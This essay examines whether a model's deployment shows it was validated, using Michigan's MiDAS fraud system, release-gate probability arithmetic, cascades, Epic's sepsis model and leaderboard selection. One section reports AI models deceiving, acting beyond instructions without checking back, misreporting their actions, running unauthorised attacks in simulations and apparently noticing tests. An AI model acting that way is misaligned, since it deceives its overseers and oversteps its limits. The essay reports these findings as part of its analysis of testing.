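# Does deployment show that an AI model has been validated?

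## What people infer from the fact that a model is in use

Validation means gathering evidence that a model does what its promoters claim, for the people and the use they intend it for. Deployment, or release, means putting a model into real use, where its outputs affect people. Validation should come before deployment, so outsiders often infer that somebody must have checked a model that is in use. They make this inference about recommender systems, credit scores and products built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own). The inference is sometimes right, depending on why the model went into use and where the evidence about it comes from.

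### A fraud detector in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which handled unemployment claims and checked them for fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages employers had paid and the benefits a claimant had drawn, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, received a finding of intentional fraud. So did anyone who ticked certain boxes, even if they denied giving false information on purpose. MiDAS had no programming that could establish intent. It then billed the claimant for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and if the claimant did not pay, the agency seized tax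 refunds and garnished wages. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a penalty of $28,380 on $7,095 in benefits.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A first state review covered some of the 53,633 cases flagged by then and found the system wrong 93 percent of the time, as Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). A larger final review reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 cases that the computer had settled alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Most later accounts give an early count of "over 20,000" people falsely accused, but nearly 40,000 residents had had their findings reversed by 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment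 insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Most of the reversals involved people who had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat.

The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed hand-written decision rules and was not trained on data. This makes little difference here, because people who infer from a system's use that it has been tested seldom know how it works.

### Validation and what people mistake for it

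Developers validate models in several ways, including offline evaluations, which test a model on stored data without showing its outputs to users, and A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a new version and compare them with users of the old one. The model being considered for release is the candidate, and the model currently in use is the incumbent. A release gate is a test or review that a candidate must pass before release, so advice is not a gate. For example, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Stephen Geskey, who headed the Michigan agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The record does not show when he gave this advice, but nobody had to act on it.

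Validating a model means establishing a particular claim about it, so the statement "this model has been validated" is incomplete without that claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes this view of validation from educational and psychological testing, where validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score. The paper gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result is fairly good evidence that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the testers measured.

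Verification means checking whether the builders made the system to its specification. The contractor Fast Enterprises coded the decision rules that the agency supplied, and Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, testified that apart from a hiccup here or there MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do". She seems to have been right about the rules. But the specification itself treated claimants' silence as guilt, and checking the code against it would not have revealed that problem. MiDAS also had plain faults. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained, published in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, show judges throwing out fraud findings from April 2014 because MiDAS had not considered documents that claimants had already sent in.

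Approval means that someone with the authority to let a system go ahead did so, for whatever reason. The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions managed the MiDAS project. An agency manager said that CSG mainly kept the project on schedule and on budget and made sure that the system had the functions the agency had asked for. CSG's two reports from 2014 mostly praised gains in efficiency. An approval on those grounds can be sincere without showing whether the people accused of fraud had committed it.

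In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) compared models' popularity with their performance. They tested the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral) from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial text. The rank correlation between downloads and performance was never higher than 0.27, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. After further training on each task, the correlation ranged from about −0.15 to 0.21.

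The top 100 models account for over 99.99 percent of downloads in the category, so most of the ranking compares models that hardly anyone uses and provides little evidence about how people choose among the few popular ones. One of the paper's examples is a model that ranked 12th in downloads and 266th in performance on easy tweets. The tweets are in English, but the model is labelled as German in its name, so its users may have chosen well for their purpose. Popularity is still a poor guide to quality on a given task, and it is associated with other factors. *Learning From the Best*, a 2026 comparison of 66,909 Hugging Face models, found that popular models consistently had longer documentation, more code examples and more links.

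### The inference and its two circles

Written out, the reasoning runs:

1. This model is in use.
2. Developers and buyers test a model adequately before they put it into use.
3. So somebody tested this model adequately.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is usually easy to check, so its success depends mainly on the second. That premise is a claim about how organisations behave, which is true of some and false of others, and MiDAS is a counterexample. It also cannot support the conclusion when its own truth depends on that conclusion, which can happen in two ways.

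Trust in a model can lead to its deployment, which people then take as a reason to trust it. An engineer picks a model because a well-known company made it. A second engineer picks it because the first did, and a third because it now has two users. After ten such adoptions, the model has ten users but no new test results. There is some evidence that people choose models this way. Engineers interviewed for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) commonly took models from companies such as Google and Meta because "the datasets are carefully cleaned". This reason is a belief about the company's habits rather than a result on the engineer's own task. The review *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) reports that popularity affects the choice of a model more than maintenance and quality do.

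*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust in a model. Trust is warranted only if the model's ability to do the job caused it. Warranted trust can be extrinsic, meaning that it comes from trust in the process by which someone tested the model. Adoption can pass warranted trust from one user to the next, but only if someone tested the model at the start of the chain, however many users follow.

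The reasoning can also be circular because the deployed model produces the data by which people judge it. Under the Michigan rules, a fraud finding became final if the claimant did not protest within 30 days. The state's final review counted 4,955 cases that had been through appeals and 62,784 in which nobody had appealed, so about 93 percent of the findings stood unchallenged (by coincidence, the same figure as the error rate in the first review). An official who took the lack of appeals as agreement would have thought the system very accurate. Reviewers later reversed about 70 percent of the unchallenged findings. Many claimants had not appealed because notification errors meant they learned of the finding only after the deadline. The official would also have been misled by the growth of the state fund that held penalties and interest from people accused of fraud, which went from a little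 over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

Recommender systems and credit models have the same difficulty, but it is harder to see. Recommender systems learn from clicks on items they selected, and lenders check credit models against the repayments of applicants they accepted. One independent test can break circular trust in a model, but when the model shapes its own evidence, collecting more of that evidence repeats the error with a larger sample. Somebody has to look at cases the model did not select or outcomes it did not influence, which in Michigan required people to reread the files.

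### Who draws the inference, and who pays

When users rely on a model at work, they infer from its deployment that it has been validated. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes physicians who trusted a program for outlining the colon in medical images. Its makers had tested it on a relatively large dataset from three imaging machines, but the physicians were probably unaware of how little the sample varied. They mistakenly applied the test results to patients the test may not have covered. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "calibration debt", a mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence justifies. The mismatch can grow for years unnoticed because nothing in the tool's daily use measures it.

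Buyers infer from lists of earlier customers that a system has been validated. Fast Enterprises' *Unemployment Insurance Software* (2021), a sales brochure, lists Michigan's unemployment agency among the firm's clients, with the project dates, beside a statement that the company delivers "on time and on budget". That may well be true of the Michigan project, but a reader in another state's unemployment office could easily take it to mean that the system also worked. A buyer risks losing money and being sued. Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million, and the State of Michigan (2022) announced a further $20 million to settle a class action. A court approved the settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 plaintiffs, as Carr reported in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

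A regulator who takes wide use as reassurance risks acting late. In November 2015, the US Department of Labor formally found that MiDAS's automatic findings broke federal rules. This was two years after the system launched and about three months after the agency using it had turned those findings off.

Developers who build the next version of a model, or a product that contains someone else's, risk building on faults they never looked for. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 downstream developers and surveyed 86 for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. Most knew how AI components fail, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when choosing a model, which is when an untested assumption is easiest to catch. If a team also judges a new model by whether it beats the one in use, the comparison may be with a model that nobody validated.

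The people who lost most in Michigan had not chosen the system or inferred anything from its use. The two agency supervisors who remained as defendants in the federal suit won immunity on appeal because the last four plaintiffs had not shown that the supervisors violated clearly established law, according to the court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* on FindLaw.

### The functionality assumption

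*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which opens with MiDAS, gave the first full statement of the problem. It criticizes what it calls the functionality assumption, the unspoken premise in much writing on AI policy and ethics that deployed systems work. Raji and colleagues found this assumption among critics of AI as well as promoters. Few ethics guidelines mention that a product might not do what its sellers advertise. Audits of hiring software check whether it selects different groups at similar rates but rarely test whether it can pick good employees. Raji and colleagues note exceptions, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software, which heavily emphasize performance.

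"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues against the assumption that deployed AI works, using cases from a public repository of AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals help compile. From more than 800 cases, the researchers kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which a technology presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven had caused the reported harm by failing. They divided the cases among themselves, tagged each with the cause of failure, and merged and revised the tags in meetings until they had four classes.

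| Class of failure | What it covers | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No available data could support the prediction, in principle or in practice | Software that claimed to infer criminality from a person's appearance |
| Engineering failures | Bad design, bad implementation, missing safety features | Idaho set Medicaid limits with a formula whose makers had thrown out two-thirds of their records |
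| Post-deployment failures | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks, uses that nobody planned for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | False, overstated or misleading claims about a product | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that accountants mostly did by hand |

MiDAS would count as an engineering failure in several ways. The classes of failure also differ in what a test before release could have caught. A careful trial might well have exposed the problems with Idaho's formula. Post-deployment failures can happen even after an honest test, because the system may meet conditions the testers never tried. So knowing that a model was adequately tested before release isn't enough to conclude that it works now.

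The 283 cases in Raji and colleagues' paper are enough to refute the idea that any system in use must work. They don't support the paper's opening sentence, "Deployed AI systems often do not work", if "often" refers to a failure rate, because a repository of incidents doesn't count the systems that caused no trouble. The paper's sorting of failures by cause is less secure than the evidence that the failures happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which covers a similar database, cites several critics who argue that press reports generally lack the technical detail needed to explain why a system failed. Raji and colleagues also dismissed worries about very capable AI as premature. Progress since 2022 has made that judgement outdated, but their case against assuming that a given product works doesn't depend on it.

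Later work has mostly extended the argument. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces the taxonomy and applies the concern to general-purpose models. It adds that it is technically hard to assess what such a model can do or to predict how it will perform as part of a larger system. A developer may therefore release a model in good faith while misjudging its abilities.

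Surveys of American hospitals give a rough idea of how often models in use have been evaluated. In 2025, 81 percent of hospitals reported using some form of AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, of the hospitals using machine learning in 2023, 62.6 percent said they had evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models, and 45 percent said they had evaluated bias. In 2024 the figures were 70.7 and 56.9 percent, and 58.1 percent said they evaluated or monitored models after putting them into service. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and their evaluations may not have been adequate. Some of the other hospitals may have relied on their suppliers' tests, which could be good but done on different patients.

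## How much a decision to release or adopt a model tells an outsider

An outsider seldom sees the tests behind a release, but the decision to release can be evidence of the model's quality. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the developer would have been to release a bad model. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this strength.

### The arithmetic of a release

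Call a model adequate if it does what its promoters claim for the use in question. The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A 60 percent chance that a model is adequate means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Once the developer releases the model, the odds become:

odds that the released model is adequate = prior odds × P(released | adequate) / P(released | inadequate)

The prior odds are the odds the outsider would have given before hearing of the release. P(released | adequate) is the chance that the developer releases a model, given that it is adequate.

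Take 100 candidate models, 60 of them adequate. A weak gate lets through 95 percent of the adequate models and 80 percent of the inadequate ones, so 57 adequate and 32 inadequate models reach the public. Someone who comes across one of these 89 models can be 64 percent sure that it is adequate, hardly more than before. A strict gate also lets through 95 percent of the adequate models but only 10 percent of the others. It releases 57 and 4, and the figure rises to 93 percent. The same two gates give different answers for other priors:

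| Chance that a candidate is adequate | After passing the weak gate | After passing the strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 70% |
| 60% | 64% | 93% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

If only a fifth of the candidate models are adequate, about three in ten of those released are inadequate, even with the strict gate. This matters for products that attempt something nobody knows how to do, because the prior probability that such a model is adequate should be very low.

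Most developers already release nearly all their adequate models, so raising that share would tell an outsider little more. If the weak gate let through every adequate model instead of 95 percent, the probability that a released model is adequate would rise from 64 to 65 percent. If it instead let through 40 percent of the inadequate models rather than 80, the probability would rise to 78 percent. The most useful single question for an outsider to ask a developer is therefore how often its tests have stopped an inadequate model.

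Outsiders usually have to guess how strict the gate is. One who thinks the weak and the strict gate equally likely should average their pass rates for inadequate models, which gives 45 percent, and can then be 76 percent sure that a released model is adequate. Outsiders also have to do the calculation separately for each claim. A gate that tests for deception may be strict about deception but let through many models that give bad tax advice. For tax advice the ratio is then about 1, so release is almost no evidence that the model's advice is good.

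### What sets the ratio

Testing keeps an inadequate model from the public only if the tests reveal the fault and somebody stops the release because of it. If the tests catch a fraction *d* of inadequate models, and managers act on a fraction *b* of the bad results, then P(released | inadequate) = 1 − *d* × *b*. In the strict gate above, the tests catch nine inadequate models in ten and managers act on every bad result. If managers acted on only one bad result in four, with the same tests, 78 percent of inadequate models would be released. A release would then raise an outsider's probability that the model is adequate from 60 percent to only 66 percent.

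So a developer can have excellent tests and still release a model despite what they find. In Michigan the head of the policy unit advised against the fraud rules but could not block them, so *b* was near zero for that objection. Deadlines can reduce both numbers, because a shorter test period leaves more faults undiscovered, and stopping a launch is harder once the company has announced a date and customers are waiting. Commercial pressure mainly lowers *b*, because someone has to weigh a doubtful test result against revenue that looks certain. Managers can also give one kind of evidence more weight than another, as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did in 2025 when it launched an update to its GPT-4o model although some expert testers had felt that something was off.

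Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that American health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. For a hospital that does this, *d* is zero. Unless it relied on somebody else's test, its decision to adopt has no value as evidence, however careful its managers are in other ways.

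### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond its instructions without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to report its actions accurately.

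OpenAI had reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the company as launching models "at breakneck speed" and expecting this one to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Jackson notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that the news came out the day before OpenAI's DevDay event, and that some users promised to switch to models from its competitor Anthropic. Jackson also considers the theory that OpenAI cancelled the launch to excite investors, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. A company that did not enforce its release requirements would probably have released the model.

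The same arithmetic applies to the cancellation. With 60 adequate candidates in every 100, the strict gate stops 39 and the weak gate 11, so the strict gate is about three and a half times as likely to stop a candidate. Someone who first thought the two gates equally likely should now be 78 percent sure that OpenAI's gate is the strict one. Their confidence that its next release is adequate should rise from 76 to 85 percent.

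But OpenAI had also released three GPT-6 models that same month, Astra, Sol and Luna. Three releases and one stop have a probability of about 8.9 percent under the strict gate and 7.8 percent under the weak one, so this record barely helps to tell the gates apart, and confidence in the next release falls back to 77 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because they treat the four models as unrelated candidates, which they surely were not, and a real gate may not resemble either of these two. Still, they show why one well-publicised cancellation should change an outsider's view less than it seems to. The cancellation proves that the gate can stop a model, but to learn how often it does, an outsider would need the whole list of candidates, including any that the company dropped quietly.

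On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently elsewhere, but Jackson quotes a researcher at the institute who said that it also attacked targets it had described as real. Whether OpenAI was wrong to release GPT-6 Astra depends on what standard a model should meet before release, but OpenAI's shelving of one model did not guarantee that the other was safe.

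OpenAI said that it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. One purpose of a gate is to send models back for repair, but a developer who keeps resubmitting a model until it passes can make a strict gate fairly weak, even if the test stays the same. If an inadequate model has a one in ten chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, it has a 41 percent chance of passing within five attempts.

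Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one making it. Letting other people see the tests would be an easier improvement, and would help outsiders estimate the ratio. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, a scheme it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If they report how many faulty models the internal tests catch, outsiders will not have to guess as much.

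### When everyone follows everyone else

Many users never learn why a developer released a model, but they know that other people use it. Two 1992 papers on herd behaviour explain why a hundred adopters can be no better evidence than one, even when every adopter is rational and has some information.

The economist Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* describes a hundred people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone slightly favours A at first, but 99 of them then receive private information that B is better. The other person, whose information favours A, happens to choose first and picks A. The second person sees this choice, which cancels out their own information, so they follow their initial preference and also pick A. The third person is in the same position, and all hundred end up in A.

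Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this phenomenon an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when people who have seen others' earlier choices do best to copy them, regardless of their own information. A simple version of the model lets us calculate how often a cascade leads people to the wrong choice.

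Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers decide one after another whether to buy it. Each runs a private test that is right two times in three and can see the earlier buyers' choices but not their test results.

1. The first buyer follows their own test.
2. The second does the same as the first if their test agrees. If it disagrees, the two results cancel and the second buyer tosses a coin.
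3. If the first two both adopted, the third adopts whatever their own test shows. Two adoptions in a row are 2.5 times as likely for a good product as for a bad one, while an unfavourable test is only twice as likely for a bad one. The odds are still 5 to 4 that the product is good.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted in any case, so the third adoption adds nothing. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them.

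Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two buyers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third buyer is in the same position as the first.

If the product is bad, the first buyer adopts it with probability 1/3. If the first adopts, the second does too with probability 2/3, because either their test is wrong (1/3) or it is right but the coin toss favors adopting (1/3). Both therefore adopt with probability 2/9. Similarly, both refuse with probability 5/9, and in the other 2/9 of cases they split and the process starts again. The chance that everyone ends up adopting the product is therefore 2/9 divided by 7/9, or 2/7, compared with 5/7 for a good product. Once four buyers have chosen, a cascade has begun 95 percent of the time.

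An outsider who sees one person adopt a product, and knows that person decided alone, can be 67 percent sure that the product is good. If a hundred people in a row adopt it, each seeing the earlier choices, the figure is 71 percent. The last 98 people also tested the product, but their results had no effect on what anyone did, so nobody else can learn from them. If the same hundred people had decided without seeing one another's choices, even a 60 to 40 vote for adoption would have given odds of about a million to one that the product was good.

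Better tests reduce the problem, but even when private tests are right nine times in ten, everyone still adopts a bad product about 6 percent of the time. Cascades are also fragile because they are based on so little information. In the example, if one test result against the product is published, the next buyer will pay attention to their own result again, even if the published test is no more accurate than a private one.

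Real buyers differ from those in the cascade model. They have different needs, some know more than others, and they talk to each other about results as well as choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later research, describes how learning from others can pool information efficiently but stops altogether in a cascade. Which happens depends largely on what people can see. Download counts on Hugging Face show only choices, the condition under which cascades arise. If users published their test results beside their choices, later users could combine those results.

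### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model itself on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

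In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) judged that nobody had adequately evaluated how well the model identified patients with sepsis, despite its wide use. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adult patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the scores the model had calculated for each patient every 15 minutes with a definition of sepsis that combined federal surveillance criteria, diagnostic codes and clinical signs. By this definition, 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent, involved sepsis.

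Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. In only 183 of the cases it caught had clinicians not given antibiotics in time, which is when an alert is most useful. Of the patients it flagged, 12 percent had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate eight people to find one case.

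The two sets of figures differed mostly because each side counted different things as success. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input, which Wong, Currey and colleagues list among the likely causes of its poor results. A model can score well on such a test by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, when the doctor has little need of the alert. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. So Epic did test its model before release, but it tested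 a claim that was less useful to the hospitals.

Later studies largely agreed with the Michigan result on average, but the model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. AUCs in individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. A model that worked well at one hospital could therefore easily do worse at another with different patients.

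There is little evidence that this model spread through a cascade. Hospitals may well have looked at what others were doing, but they also had reasons in common. Clinical guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis, and 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems already used Epic's software. If hundreds of hospitals each turn on a feature of a system they have already bought, without copying one another, their number is no better evidence of validation than a cascade would be.

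A pure cascade also doesn't fit well with what happened after 2021. One good public test should have ended it, and several appeared, yet by Epic's count more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. Some may have tested it and found it worked well enough for their patients, and others may have lacked the time or money to change, but their continued use isn't evidence for either explanation.

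Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Hospitals can train this version on their own patients' records, and its definition of sepsis is no longer based on billing codes. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but the first independent study to test it across several health systems did not come out until February 2026, more than three years after the release.

### Adopters who run their own tests

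That study is also the best counterevidence to the points so far about adoption. Four health systems that had adopted the second version measured its performance on their own patients, across 227,091 encounters. Adopters that test a model this way add evidence, and in this case it was fairly good for Epic. The new version beat the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84, and the result was broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

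| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The differences between the rows limit how well the results apply to other hospitals. If the University of Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, perhaps far fewer. All four systems had also first trained the model on their own records, so the results don't apply to a hospital that skips this step. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally.

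The researchers also acknowledge that an alert could prompt the orders that later made it look correct, because the study identified sepsis partly from the cultures and antibiotics that clinicians ordered while receiving the model's alerts. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

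Tests by different adopters also need to have different weaknesses for their combined results to be much stronger evidence than one test. If ten hospitals all check a model against billing codes, they will all miss the fault that Singh described, and their agreement will seem like stronger evidence than it is.

Most outsiders can't tell which adopters tested the model. Suppose that one hospital in five runs a test as good as the strict gate and follows the result, while the other four adopt regardless. Each adoption then multiplies the odds that the model is adequate by 1.2. Ten independent adoptions multiply them by about 6.6, while one adoption by a hospital known to have run the test would multiply them by 9.5. The figure of 6.6 also assumes that the outsider would have heard about any refusals, which a supplier's customer list leaves out. Refusals are worth looking for because one outweighs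 all ten adoptions. In this example, 18 percent of hospitals would refuse an inadequate model and 1 percent an adequate one, so a single refusal divides the odds by about 18.

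## Why the candidate that wins the tests looks better than it is

Developers usually train several candidate models, test them all and release the one with the highest score, which they may then quote as proof that the model is good. Even if every test was honest, that score is probably too high, because luck helped the model win. This tendency is known as the winner's curse.

### Ten equally good chatbots

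Suppose a company has ten versions of a customer service chatbot. Each would resolve 70 percent of customers' questions in the long run, but the company doesn't know this.

1. The company tries each version on a different sample of 400 conversations. With samples of this size, the standard deviation of a score, or its typical distance from the true 70 percent, is 2.3 percentage points.
2. Some versions happen to get easy conversations and score above 70 percent, while others get hard ones and score below.
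3. The company picks the version with the highest score. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the winner scores about 73.5 percent.
4. The company announces that its new chatbot resolves 73.5 percent of questions. After release it resolves 70 percent.

Each of the company's ten scores was unbiased on its own, but picking the highest introduced a bias. With only two versions, the winner would score about 71.3 percent on average. With 27 versions, it would average 74.6 percent, which is about 2 standard deviations too high.

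The curse doesn't depend on the candidates being equally good. The highest score can never be lower than candidate A's score, so over many repetitions its average can't be lower than A's average, which is A's true quality. The same holds for every other candidate, including the best one. In symbols, where E means the average over repetitions and X₁ to Xₙ are the scores:

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ])

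The two sides are equal only if the best candidate gets the top score every time.

Quoting a margin of error doesn't solve the problem. The usual 95 percent interval around a score should miss the true value one time in 20. It misses about 22 percent of the time when the score is the highest of ten equally good candidates, and about half the time when it is the highest of 27.

Testing many candidates weakens a release gate, just as repeated attempts with one model do. If a developer puts ten inadequate candidates through the strict gate from the previous section and their results are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one passes.

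The curse is weaker when scores are less noisy. In the chatbot example, testing on four times as many conversations would halve it. It is also weaker when one candidate is far better than the rest, since that candidate would win without luck. Testing every version on the same conversations helps too, because an easy set then raises all the scores together.

### The winner may still be the best choice

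The company in the example did nothing wrong by choosing the winner, since the other nine versions were no better, but it was wrong to believe the winner's score. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these issues by defining three quantities. Suppose version A would really resolve 72 percent of questions and version B 70 percent, but A scores 73 in the test and B scores 74, so the company picks B.

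- The selective winner's curse is the winner's score minus the winner's true quality: 74 − 70 = 4 points.
- The global winner's curse is the winner's score minus the true quality of the best candidate: 74 − 72 = 2 points.
- Regret is the true quality of the best candidate minus that of the winner: 72 − 70 = 2 points.

The winner's score cancels out when the second quantity is subtracted from the first, which gives the identity:

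selective curse − global curse = regret

A corrected score can be right about the best candidate and still be too high, by the amount of the regret, for the one the company picked. Anyone who quotes a score as evidence about a released model needs the selective curse to be small. A manager who only has to choose a version cares about regret, because it depends on which version wins and not on what anyone believes about its score.

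Berman and colleagues compared nine ways of handling the winner's curse by simulating experiments with two versions and 20 to 100 participants, running each setup 20,000 times. One method, cross-fitting, splits the data in half, picks the winner on one half and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. Another, the bootstrap, draws many random resamples from the data, picks a winner in each, and uses the average overshoot to correct the original score. No method was best for every purpose. The table gives Berman and colleagues' recommendations for reducing the average error, with the true gap between the versions measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

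| True gap | To predict how the winner will perform | To estimate how good the best version is | To choose a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Take the highest score |
| 0.8 | Use the score as it is | Use the score as it is | Take the highest score |

A developer seldom knows the true gap, so it can't tell which row applies. The last column is easier to use, because choosing the highest uncorrected score was never worse than the alternatives. Setting data aside to get an unbiased score can make the choice worse. With 400 conversations each for versions A and B above, the company would pick the worse one 27 percent of the time, or 33 percent if it used only half the conversations to choose. The bootstrap avoids this problem because it uses all the data to choose and then corrects the score.

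### Meta's 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then fits a statistical model called Bradley-Terry to the votes, which gives each language model a strength β. The chance that model i beats model j is 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)), so it depends only on the difference between their strengths. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes.

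Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that a few large developers had benefited from selection on the Arena leaderboard. They examined about 2 million contests between models and the leaderboard's history from January 2024 to April 2025, which covered 243 models from 42 developers. Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names but left these tests out of its published data. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had trained it.

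Shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, researchers found 27 variants on the main leaderboard whose responses named Meta as their developer. They found 10 for Google and 7 for Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts are approximate, because a language model's responses about who developed it can be incorrect. Some of the researchers disclosed that they also worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

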